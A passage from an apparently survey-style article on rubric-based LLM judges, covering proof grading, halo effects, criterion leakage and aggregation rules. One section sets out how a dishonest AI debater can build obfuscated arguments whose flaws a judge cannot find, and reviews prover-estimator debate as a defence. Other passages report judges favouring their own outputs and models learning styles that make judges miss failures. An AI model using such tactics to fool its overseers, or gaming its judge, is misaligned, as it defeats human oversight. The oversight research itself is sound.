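| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 61.3% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 39.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 39.7% |

When more than one expert graded the same proof, they came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

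The marking scheme alone raised every judge's agreement by 18 to 35 percentage points. It narrowed the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and o3 from 16 points to about 4, but GPT-4o remained far behind. A good scheme can therefore make up for a judge's lack of ability, but only up to a point.

Part of this gain came from knowing how many points each step was worth, rather than from finding errors, because the experts had graded with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, its agreement with the experts fell. This may also be why the reference solution alone helped less, since it contains the mathematics but not how many points a half-finished argument earns.

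Another result is better evidence that unaided judges miss errors. Without help, o3 overrated poor proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. It also scored good proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with help. It had no solution to compare the proofs with, so it could not tell how much progress each had made.

Splitting the judge's work into stages did not make up for the missing reference solution. Judges first decided whether a proof was correct and listed its errors, then gave a grade. Even when they had the reference solution and the grading scheme, this changed the average error little. It fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini and rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3.

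Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from existing solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. A model therefore appears able to turn a solution into criteria, but someone has to find the solution first.

### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by planting subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave 48 proofs. Two experts' grades agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.76. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best of 14 models reached 0.53. With both, every model stayed below 0.70, which the researchers treat as the minimum for acceptable automatic grading.

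The help raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some small models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with it, often because they could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead. The planted errors may also explain the small gain, because a faulty proof made from the reference looks almost exactly like it, and a judge that compares the two loosely will find a match. With 48 proofs of six theorems, the exact figures are uncertain, but they give reason not to assume that a reference makes every check easy.

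The researchers also trained two small models on artificial examples of graded proofs. Qwen3.5-9B's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference and the scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it had neither. The larger Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with both, but was only 0.06 after training with neither. The models seem to have learned to apply a solution they are given, but not to grade without one.

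Ospanov and colleagues explain that unaided grading is hard because the judge has to derive a correct solution and then grade the proof against it. They also point out that nobody has a reference solution for a new theorem, and that writing a good marking scheme without one remains an open problem. Newer models that can solve olympiad problems should grade these proofs better, but they would have the same difficulty with theorems they cannot prove.

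### Models applying their own criteria

If nobody can supply criteria, the judge might write its own. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with the GER-Eval framework. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four kinds of text and used them to score outputs. The criteria were mostly sensible, and many matched ones that people had written.

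The models applied their criteria much less consistently to summaries of biomedical papers than to chatbot replies. Each model scored the same outputs twice, once with graded examples in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.95 for chatbot replies, but at 0.25 to 0.71 for biomedical summaries. On the summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same score only 41% of the time.

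The five models also disagreed about what the criteria meant in practice. When they scored open-ended conversations on GPT-4o's "depth" criterion, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. For biomedical summaries, it was 0.16 on GPT-4o's "accuracy" criterion and 0.00 on its "terminology use" criterion. Any of these models can write "uses medical terms correctly" without knowing enough to check the terms.

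Missing knowledge is probably not the only reason agreement was low on the biomedical summaries. Agreement was also close to zero for "clarity" and "conciseness", which take little medical knowledge to judge. The summaries may have been so similar in quality that the scores mostly reflected small random differences. GPT-4o's two sets of scores fit this explanation, since they were identical 92% of the time but correlated at only 0.53. The models tested are also old now. Siro and colleagues give good evidence that self-written criteria can fail on specialized text, but they don't cleanly measure how much of the failure comes from missing knowledge.

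### The obfuscated arguments problem

The errors discussed so far were accidental or planted by a researcher. A capable system could also arrange its argument to make an error hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in tests of AI debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight in which two systems defend different answers. They split their arguments into smaller claims until they disagree about something simple enough for a human to judge. The tests used human debaters, and a dishonest one could often win in the following way.

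1. The dishonest debater has a wrong answer to defend and looks for a related subclaim. It should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
3. The debater then defends the subclaim with further subclaims of the same kind, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.
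4. The result is a long argument in which nearly every step is right and every step looks plausible. Even its author may not know which steps are wrong.
5. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from having solved the problem another way. But that knowledge does not locate the flaw, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
6. The judge picks a few steps, checks them and finds them correct.

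The judge cannot simply side with a critic who says a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a defender who trusts it and a critic who doesn't.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, gives a simplified example of how splitting a claim into narrower ones can make it no easier to refute. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and assert that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that this is false but cannot say which range contains a factor. Someone who could always choose the right half could find a factor after about a thousand halvings, and nobody is known to have factored this number.

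Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, since a search through all possible factors looks very different from a short proof. They were more worried by physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. They did not systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws, so it is unclear how often a determined search would find them.

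A rubric that asks whether each step of an argument is sound has this problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge that checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of including the wrong one. Checking every step does not help much either, because a judge that is right about 95% of steps would wrongly flag about 50 sound ones.

Random checks work better when an argument can tolerate more errors. If the conclusion would fail only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 random checks of a failed argument would find at least one bad step 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot rest on arguments of either kind.

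An honest system may have to make long arguments, because spelling out an expert's tacit knowledge in steps anyone could check takes a lot of space. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a human can judge may be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. The prover loses points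 if it named the wrong direction. Otherwise it gains points, and it gains more the further off the estimator was.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can gain many points only by picking out a probability that is badly wrong, but it doesn't know which subclaim is false, and the probabilities for the other 99 are off by only one percentage point. The estimator can therefore express its doubt honestly without locating the error.

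The same tactic threatens a truthful prover. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest estimator can still give each a 99% chance and reject the conclusion. The truthful prover can again object only to errors of one percentage point. For this reason, the method needs a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. In plain words, small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

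probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ should be a small number. The bound has to hold even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination.

Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore make the conclusion fail for certain, which gives ρ = 4. If the chance of error is 1%, the conclusion fails at most 4% of the time. For the chain of 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion fail for certain.

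Under these rules, a truthful prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. Even when the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can avoid losing, on average, to a dishonest prover. The method is therefore designed to err by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so the method may reject a correct proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could use Lean to check the mathematical parts and debate to check claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so any single verdict may be wrong. It assumes that the human judges the last small claim correctly, so it does not cover systematic human errors.

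The amount of computation also limits the method. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. Going from 5 subclaims to 10 multiplies the bound by about 65,000, so in practice each round can have only a few subclaims, not the 100 in the example. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The results are purely theoretical and don't show how often real arguments about medicine, law or policy are stable.

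### How to recognize such criteria

The most direct sign that a criterion is as hard to check as the original task is that a judge grades correctly only on problems it could have solved itself. Researchers can test for this by comparing the judge's accuracy on problems it solves alone with its accuracy on problems it doesn't. If accuracy falls to about chance on the unsolved problems, the judge was probably relying on its own solutions to grade.

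Son and colleagues ran a test of this kind with research-level mathematics. As problems became harder for the judge to solve, the gap between its average scores for correct and incorrect solutions shrank sharply, but some gap remained even on problems the judge almost never solved. Checking was therefore still somewhat easier than solving, though perhaps not by enough to rely on.

The judges also seem to have relied on presentation when they could not follow the mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems. Experts' solutions were often brief, while models' wrong solutions could look complete. The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that this judge had scored above average although they had scored poorly on another test. Of these, 71% were missing steps that a reader would need to check the result.

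That other test puts a candidate solution in a model's prompt and has the model answer related questions with known answers, instead of judging the solution directly. A correct solution should help with those questions more than a wrong one. With GPT-OSS-120B, the solution that ranked first was correct 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the same model judged the solutions. On easier competition problems, ordinary judging did better, probably because the model could answer the related questions without help. The test also requires someone to write and solve the related questions. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each original problem with its related questions and solutions.

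Low accuracy on problems the judge could not solve does not prove that it needed the answer, because wrong solutions to hard problems may also contain subtler mistakes. To check, researchers can give the judge a correct solution to each problem and have it grade the same outputs again. If accuracy recovers, the judge was missing the answer. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since its accuracy on JudgeBench was near chance and rose once its rubric drew on sample answers from a stronger model. If accuracy stays low, as it did for many models with the planted errors, the judge cannot follow the argument even when it has the solution, and a better reference will not help.

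## Whether verdicts on separate criteria are really separate

Even if a judge can check every criterion, its verdicts may influence one another. In the paracetamol example, the judge accepted a doubtful warning sign when it checked the criteria together but rejected it when it checked them separately. One possible reason is cross-criterion leakage, in which a verdict depends on the other criteria in the prompt or on the verdicts the judge has already given. Another is a halo effect, in which a general impression of the output, or one conspicuous quality, shifts the scores on other criteria in the same direction. The two can overlap, since a favourable verdict on one criterion may make the judge more lenient on the next. Researchers test for leakage by changing the list of criteria while keeping the output fixed, and they can test for a halo effect by changing the output in a way that should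 not matter to the criterion.

### Halo in human raters

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character.

Some of this correlation may have been real, because intelligent cadets may also have been better leaders. The link with physique is harder to believe, but Thorndike's figures alone cannot rule it out. Essay scores have the same problem, since students who choose words well often organize their work well too.

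A simple model shows why correlations between scores cannot settle the matter. Suppose two qualities each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of r. The judge adds the same impression, with variance v and unrelated to either quality, to both scores. The correlation between the scores is then

(r + v) / (1 + v)

A correlation of 0.6 could mean that r is 0.6 and there is no halo, or that r is 0.2 and v is 1. To tell which is true, researchers need an independent measure of each quality, or ratings of the same work made under different conditions.

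Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, describes three causes of the halo effect. A rater may form a general impression, give too much weight to one striking quality, or be unable to tell two criteria apart. Separating the criteria is unlikely to help with the third cause, because a rater who thinks "coherence" and "organization" mean the same thing will score them alike even a week apart.

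### Spelling, vocabulary and the order of criteria

Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, used expert ratings as their independent measure. They had 200 trainee primary teachers rate short stories by sixth-graders who were learning English. Each trainee rated four stories on nine criteria. For each criterion, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted the trainees' scores from the experts' scores on all nine, for example

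trainee's grammar score = β₁ × experts' grammar score + β₂ × experts' spelling score + β₃ × experts' vocabulary score + …

Spelling and vocabulary each affected trainees' scores on seven of the eight other criteria. If trainees had judged grammar separately, every coefficient except β₁ would have been close to zero.

The trainees' scores for grammatical correctness correlated at 0.50 with the experts' scores. But with all nine criteria in the equation, the coefficient for grammatical correctness was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.27 for spelling and 0.24 for vocabulary. The trainees seem to have got grammar roughly right mainly because children who spelled well also tended to write grammatically. A model judge could match human labels on a criterion for the same reason, without checking that criterion.

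The equations may exaggerate the effect. Experts make mistakes too, and if their grammar scores are noisy, the equations give some of grammar's weight to related criteria such as spelling. The trainees had also given each story an overall mark before they saw the criteria, and 77% of them had never assessed English texts.

Kim compared experienced instructors' and new raters' scores for the same 30 essays. The four instructors scored one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. The eleven new raters, who had just been trained, scored all four criteria in one sitting, but they saw only one criterion at a time and could not go back. Correlations between criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 for the instructors, and from 0.60 to 0.90 for the new raters when they used the standard order. Real differences between the essays cannot explain this gap, because both groups read the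 same ones, but the instructors' greater experience might.

Changing the order of the criteria had little effect. The new raters' average correlation was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order. Two of the 11 raters gave unusually uniform scores every time. So showing people one criterion at a time does not guarantee separate judgments, perhaps because they remember what they have just decided. Separate calls to a language model share no memory, which makes isolated checking more like the instructors' sessions a week apart.

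Halo does not always make scores less accurate. Kim cites a 1989 meta-analysis that found only a weak relationship between halo and accuracy. If the goal is to rank essays by overall merit, an accurate general impression may even help. Halo does more damage when the scores on individual criteria matter, as in feedback to a student.

### Correlated scores from model judges

Researchers found similar problems in language models in 2024. Hu and colleagues altered texts to damage one quality at a time and found that model judges confused the criteria, marking texts down for qualities the change had not targeted. Stureborg and colleagues found an anchoring effect in which a judge that gave scores for several qualities in a single response let its earlier scores influence the later ones.

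In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. In a single call, each of four judges compared replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93. Some correlation is natural because good models tend to be good in several ways. But complete answers are often less concise, and a safe answer can be wrong, so correlations this high suggest that the judges were not assessing five separate qualities.

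The researchers also measured "schematic adherence", meaning how well a judge's criterion scores explain its overall verdict. They fitted the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the criterion scores and ε is the part they leave unexplained. Adherence is R², the share of the variation in o that the equation explains. The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever R² was higher.

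| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

These judges may have considered qualities that were not on the list, or given partly random verdicts. But their prompt also included an instruction to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of request. A judge that followed it would weigh style differently for a poem and a computer program, so a single equation for all requests would fit its verdicts badly. The figures therefore probably overstate how far the judges departed from the rubric. When rubric checking uses a weighted sum, the overall score cannot depart from the rubric in this way, because it is calculated directly from the criterion verdicts.

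When Feuer and colleagues had judges score each criterion separately, the raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models stayed the same. They conclude that scoring all the criteria in one call had not caused the problems they found. If so, most of the correlation between criteria must come from real differences between the models or from the judges' impressions of each reply.

### Four tests for leakage

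An August 2026 study, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), measured leakage directly. An ideal judge would give the same verdict v on criterion r whichever list contained it:

v(r, given list R) = v(r, given list R′), for all lists R and R′ that contain r

The study describes four ways to test this while keeping the output the same:

- Expansion: check a criterion alone, then as part of the full list.
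- Subsetting: check it in a short list, then in a longer list that contains the short one.
- Reordering: check the same list in different orders.
- Noise injection: add criteria written for unrelated conversations.

The tests covered four judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-32B, checked medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench against yes/no criteria. Its joint verdicts matched its isolated verdicts on every criterion in only 36% of the conversations.

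That figure makes the leakage look worse than it was, since 88.7% of the individual verdicts matched. If each verdict independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, a conversation with nine criteria would have a 34% chance of all nine matching. The test set also contained only about 50 conversations, so 36% is about 18 of them.

The next table shows how often Qwen3-32B's verdicts stayed the same, before and after the training the study proposes as a remedy. ResearchQA contains scientific questions, and FLASK contains general instructions. Judges score both on five-point scales.

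| Test | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% |
| Reordering | 90.0% → 90.8% | 74.0% → 88.8% | 70.3% → 86.2% |
| Noise injection | 89.2% → 90.5% | 72.6% → 88.5% | 69.4% → 84.7% |

Before training, three very different changes to the prompt altered nearly the same share of verdicts. Adding irrelevant criteria did about as much harm as adding relevant ones, so the content of the other criteria may not have been the main cause. Many borderline verdicts might change after almost any edit to the prompt. When the researchers repeated a test with a different random seed, the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, but those repeats used the same prompt. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning would be a useful control.

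Leakage can also push scores apart instead of pulling them together as a halo would. In one FLASK example, a model filled in a missing term with "business ethics management" and gave no source. Qwen3-14B scored the answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it checked each criterion in isolation, but 4 and 2 when it checked them jointly.

Longer lists of criteria increased the difference between Qwen3-32B's joint and isolated scores on ResearchQA but had almost no effect on HealthBench. On ResearchQA, the average difference rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, 89.5% of the model's joint and isolated verdicts matched with two criteria and 88.4% with eight.

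### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The study's remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge, without human labels, to reason about criteria it checks together as it does when it checks each one alone.

1. The judge checks the whole list and writes an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program divides this text into one analysis per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the judge processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt, and computes how likely each next word would be.
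4. Training moves the judge's own word probabilities towards the copy's. A second training objective keeps the verdicts and layout in the right format.

During training, the researchers also shuffled the criteria and sometimes added irrelevant ones.

Training made the smaller judges more consistent on all three datasets. On ResearchQA, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B's joint and isolated scores matched on every criterion rose from 22% to 59%. Training Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA also made it more consistent on FLASK, where matching scores rose from 72% to 82%. In a sample of ten ResearchQA answers, its analysis of each criterion drew less on its analyses of the others. But trained judges wrote more, which reduces how much joint checking saves. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's average response grew from 466 to 762 tokens.

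The training did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the share of conversations with fully matching verdicts stayed at 36%. The researchers suggest that its verdicts were already fairly consistent and that yes/no answers provide less information for training than scores do.

Consistency is useful only if the isolated verdicts are good. The study compared the judges' HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

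| Judge | Isolated checking | Joint checking | Joint checking after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |

Both 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they checked criteria together than when they checked each one separately. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the verdicts it gave when checking criteria separately made it more consistent but reduced its agreement with GPT-4.1 by four points. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, and the test set was small. Still, seeing the other criteria may sometimes help a weak judge understand what each one covers, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish helpful context from harmful interference.

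### Whether models show more halo than people

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, treated language models as exam markers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam and 1,400 essays in English. For the Portuguese essays, each judge scored five skills in one call.

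The analysis estimated the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each skill. It then subtracted the scores predicted by these estimates from the actual scores and measured the correlations between the remainders for different skills. These correlations, called "residual halo", are high when a judge gives an essay unexpectedly high scores on all five skills. Ordinary correlations would not have been very informative, because they were high for both judges (0.48 to 0.79) and people (0.64).

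The planned comparison suggested that the models had more residual halo than people, but the two groups' figures came from different essays, scored on different skills. The models' figures came from the Portuguese essays and the people's from two sets of English ones. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score those English essays on the same skills as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together.

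| Comparison | Model judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: Portuguese essays for models, English for people | 0.15–0.49 (average 0.26) | 0.00–0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and the models seemed to have less halo than most of the human raters. The human raters' halo estimates had risen sharply even though their scores had not changed. The new analysis estimated each essay's quality from the scores of 11 models and two people, so the models' scores largely determined the estimate. If a person thought an essay was better than the models' scores indicated, all of that person's scores for it would look unexpectedly high, and the analysis would count this as halo. Ordinary disagreement about the essay's quality may therefore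 explain part of the reversal.

Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, and acknowledges having run the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

The test of separate calls does not rely on the comparison with people. Six inexpensive judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, one skill per call. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo than before. This test was not part of the pre-registered plan, but it is good evidence that scoring all the skills in one call caused about half of the halo. It measured only halo, so it does not show whether the separate scores were more accurate.

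### What separate calls leave in place

Isolated checking removes the other criteria, their order and any earlier verdicts. But the judge still sees the whole output, including its style, length and spelling, and any of these can affect every verdict. This may explain some of the halo that remained in Sunkavalli's test.

The judge may also recognize its own writing and favour it. Pombal and colleagues measured this self-preference on instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Judges favoured their own outputs slightly more when they checked one criterion per call than when they checked all criteria together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other judges did, after a correction for its general leniency. Majority votes among judges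 from different companies reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Checking criteria separately can also create new errors. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that checked every dimension of quality at once never found more than about 15. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. Perhaps a judge that has to look for one kind of fault is more likely to report it.

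The same study tested "criteria entanglement", or halo across rubric items. A model altered pieces of creative writing to exploit it. Depending on the judge, scores rose by at least half a point for 19% to 38% of the altered pieces, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered ones. The effect was smaller in role-play, where judges assessed each dimension independently. Li and colleagues attribute this to the separate assessment, but the two tasks also used different scoring systems.

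Hiding most of the output from the judge would prevent some of the halo effect. A judge that saw only the sentence about the paracetamol dose could not be swayed by the answer's friendly tone. But it would miss a later instruction for the parent to repeat the dose after an hour. Hiding text is therefore safe only when all the evidence for a criterion is in one known place.

Developers can test whether halo remains when each criterion is checked separately by changing something irrelevant to the criterion. For example, they could add spelling mistakes to the paracetamol answer without changing the dose, the warnings or the time limits. If the judge's verdict on the dose then changes more often than it does across repeated checks of the original answer, the spelling is affecting that verdict.

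Cost is the main argument against separate calls. For ten criteria and a 50,000-token log, checking each criterion in its own call sends the judge about 500,000 tokens, while checking them all in one call sends about 50,000. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price. But joint checking saves the most on long outputs, and in RuVerBench, judges that checked several criteria per call lost the most accuracy on long outputs.

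### How many pieces of evidence a rubric provides

If one impression influences several verdicts, passing 20 checks provides fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence that a report is good. Correlation between the criteria themselves also reduces the amount of independent evidence. If correct reports are nearly always complete, even a perfect judge learns little more about a report's quality by checking completeness after correctness.

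Halo matters most when it makes a judge miss every failure in a bad output. Suppose two judges grade outputs that each fail five criteria, and each judge misses 10% of the failures. Judge A's mistakes are independent, so it misses all five failures in 1 of every 100,000 outputs. Judge B makes all its mistakes on the 10% of outputs whose polished style leads it to pass every criterion, so it misses all five in 1 of every 10.

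Both judges are equally accurate on each criterion, so they get the same scores on a benchmark that reports only accuracy per criterion. Researchers have to record how often several errors fall on the same output to see the difference. The difference also matters in training, because a model rewarded by judge B would learn to write in the style that makes the judge overlook its failures.

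## How criterion verdicts add up to an overall verdict

How much harm a judge's mistakes do depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose a judge checks ten criteria. It wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 10% of the time and catches an unsatisfied one 80% of the time. That is a balanced accuracy of 85%, better than the median judge managed on RuVerBench's coding logs. If its errors are independent, it passes a perfect output and an output with one flaw at these rates:

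| Rule | Perfect output passes | Output with one flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria must pass | 35% | 8% |
| At least nine must pass | 74% | 46% |
| At least eight must pass | 93% | 81% |
| Only the criterion with the flaw must pass | 90% | 20% |

The values in the first row are 0.9¹⁰ and 0.9⁹ × 0.2. Under "all must pass", the judge passes few flawed outputs but also rejects two thirds of the perfect ones. To pass 90% of perfect outputs, it could wrongly fail a satisfied criterion only about 1% of the time.

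With an equal-weight average, the perfect output has an expected score of 0.90 and the flawed one 0.83, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The perfect output scores higher only 57% of the time, ties 25% of the time, and scores lower 18% of the time. If the author knows in advance that a flaw is fatal, such as a dangerous dose, the rule in the last row works better.

### What ten checks are worth

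These figures assume independent errors. If any two errors have correlation r and each has variance σ², the average of n verdicts has error variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n, while the average of m independent verdicts has σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.5, ten checks are worth only m = 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The standard deviation of the perfect output's average rises from 0.09 to 0.22, about three times the 0.07 gap the judge has to detect. Adding criteria hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, or 2 here. In Sunkavalli's essay test, the residual correlation was 0.31 when the criteria were judged in one call and 0.16 when they were judged in separate calls. If those correlations were all judging error, ten checks would be worth 2.6 and 4.1 independent ones, respectively.

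Under "all must pass", correlation between the judge's errors can help good outputs. If the judge always wrongly failed either every criterion or none, a perfect output would pass 90% of the time instead of 35%.

### A panel that passes every criterion and fails the output

Developers who use several judges have to decide whether the judges vote on each criterion or on the overall verdict. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that this choice can change the result, using a case from legal scholarship in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

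| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

When liability requires two conditions, a majority of a court's judges can find each condition met while a majority finds the defendant not liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Three model judges could produce the same pattern with a rubric that requires a report to be both accurate and complete. With three criteria, a majority can pass each one even though every judge would fail the output.

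List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always avoid such inconsistencies if it accepts any rational set of individual judgments, treats all judges equally and treats all propositions alike. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this as the first of many impossibility theorems. But List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting avoids the inconsistencies if the judges' views line up along a single dimension, because the majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle. Judges who differ only in strictness meet this condition.

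Accuracy may be a better guide than consistency when combining judges' rubric verdicts. Suppose three judges have the error rates above and err independently, and an output must meet all ten criteria to pass. If the judges vote on each criterion, they pass 75% of outputs that meet every criterion and 8% of those that fail one. If each judge reaches an overall verdict and they vote on those, they pass 28% and 2% respectively. Voting on each criterion is better unless accepting a flawed output is far worse than rejecting a good one.

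### The case for simple addition

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for mechanical addition in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model adds up predictors using weights that were not fitted to the outcome, such as equal weights. In one comparison, people's predictions of graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information correlated with the actual grades at 0.33. An equal-weight sum of the same information reached 0.60, and a regression tested on new students reached 0.57. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it.

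This supports rubric checking, since experts choose the criteria and a program adds up the verdicts. It also suggests that when the sum of the verdicts and an expert's overall impression disagree, the expert may be wrong. But Dawes had actual grades to compare with, and an essay or a legal memo often has no such outcome.

Addition also works only if each quality counts in the same direction whatever the others are, and if no single fact is decisive. The first condition fails for the report whose recommendation has to match its cost analysis. Paul Meehl, whose work Dawes built on, illustrated the second with a good formula for predicting whether a man will go to the cinema, which becomes useless once you learn that he has just broken his leg. The exact weights matter little only if the predictors tend to rise and fall together.

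Equal weights don't guarantee criteria equal influence, either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score when outputs satisfy it minus the average when they don't. In the ten-criterion example, every gain is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the judge caught only 40% of failures on one criterion, its gain would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and it would have less than half the influence of each of the others.

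Correcting this imbalance mostly made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell in five of six tests, including a drop from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in the judge's least reliable verdicts. The correct ranking was based only on how many criteria each answer satisfied, so these tests don't measure agreement with experts' overall verdicts.

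### Fixed weights or a single score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion and a program computes a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one score from 1 to 10.

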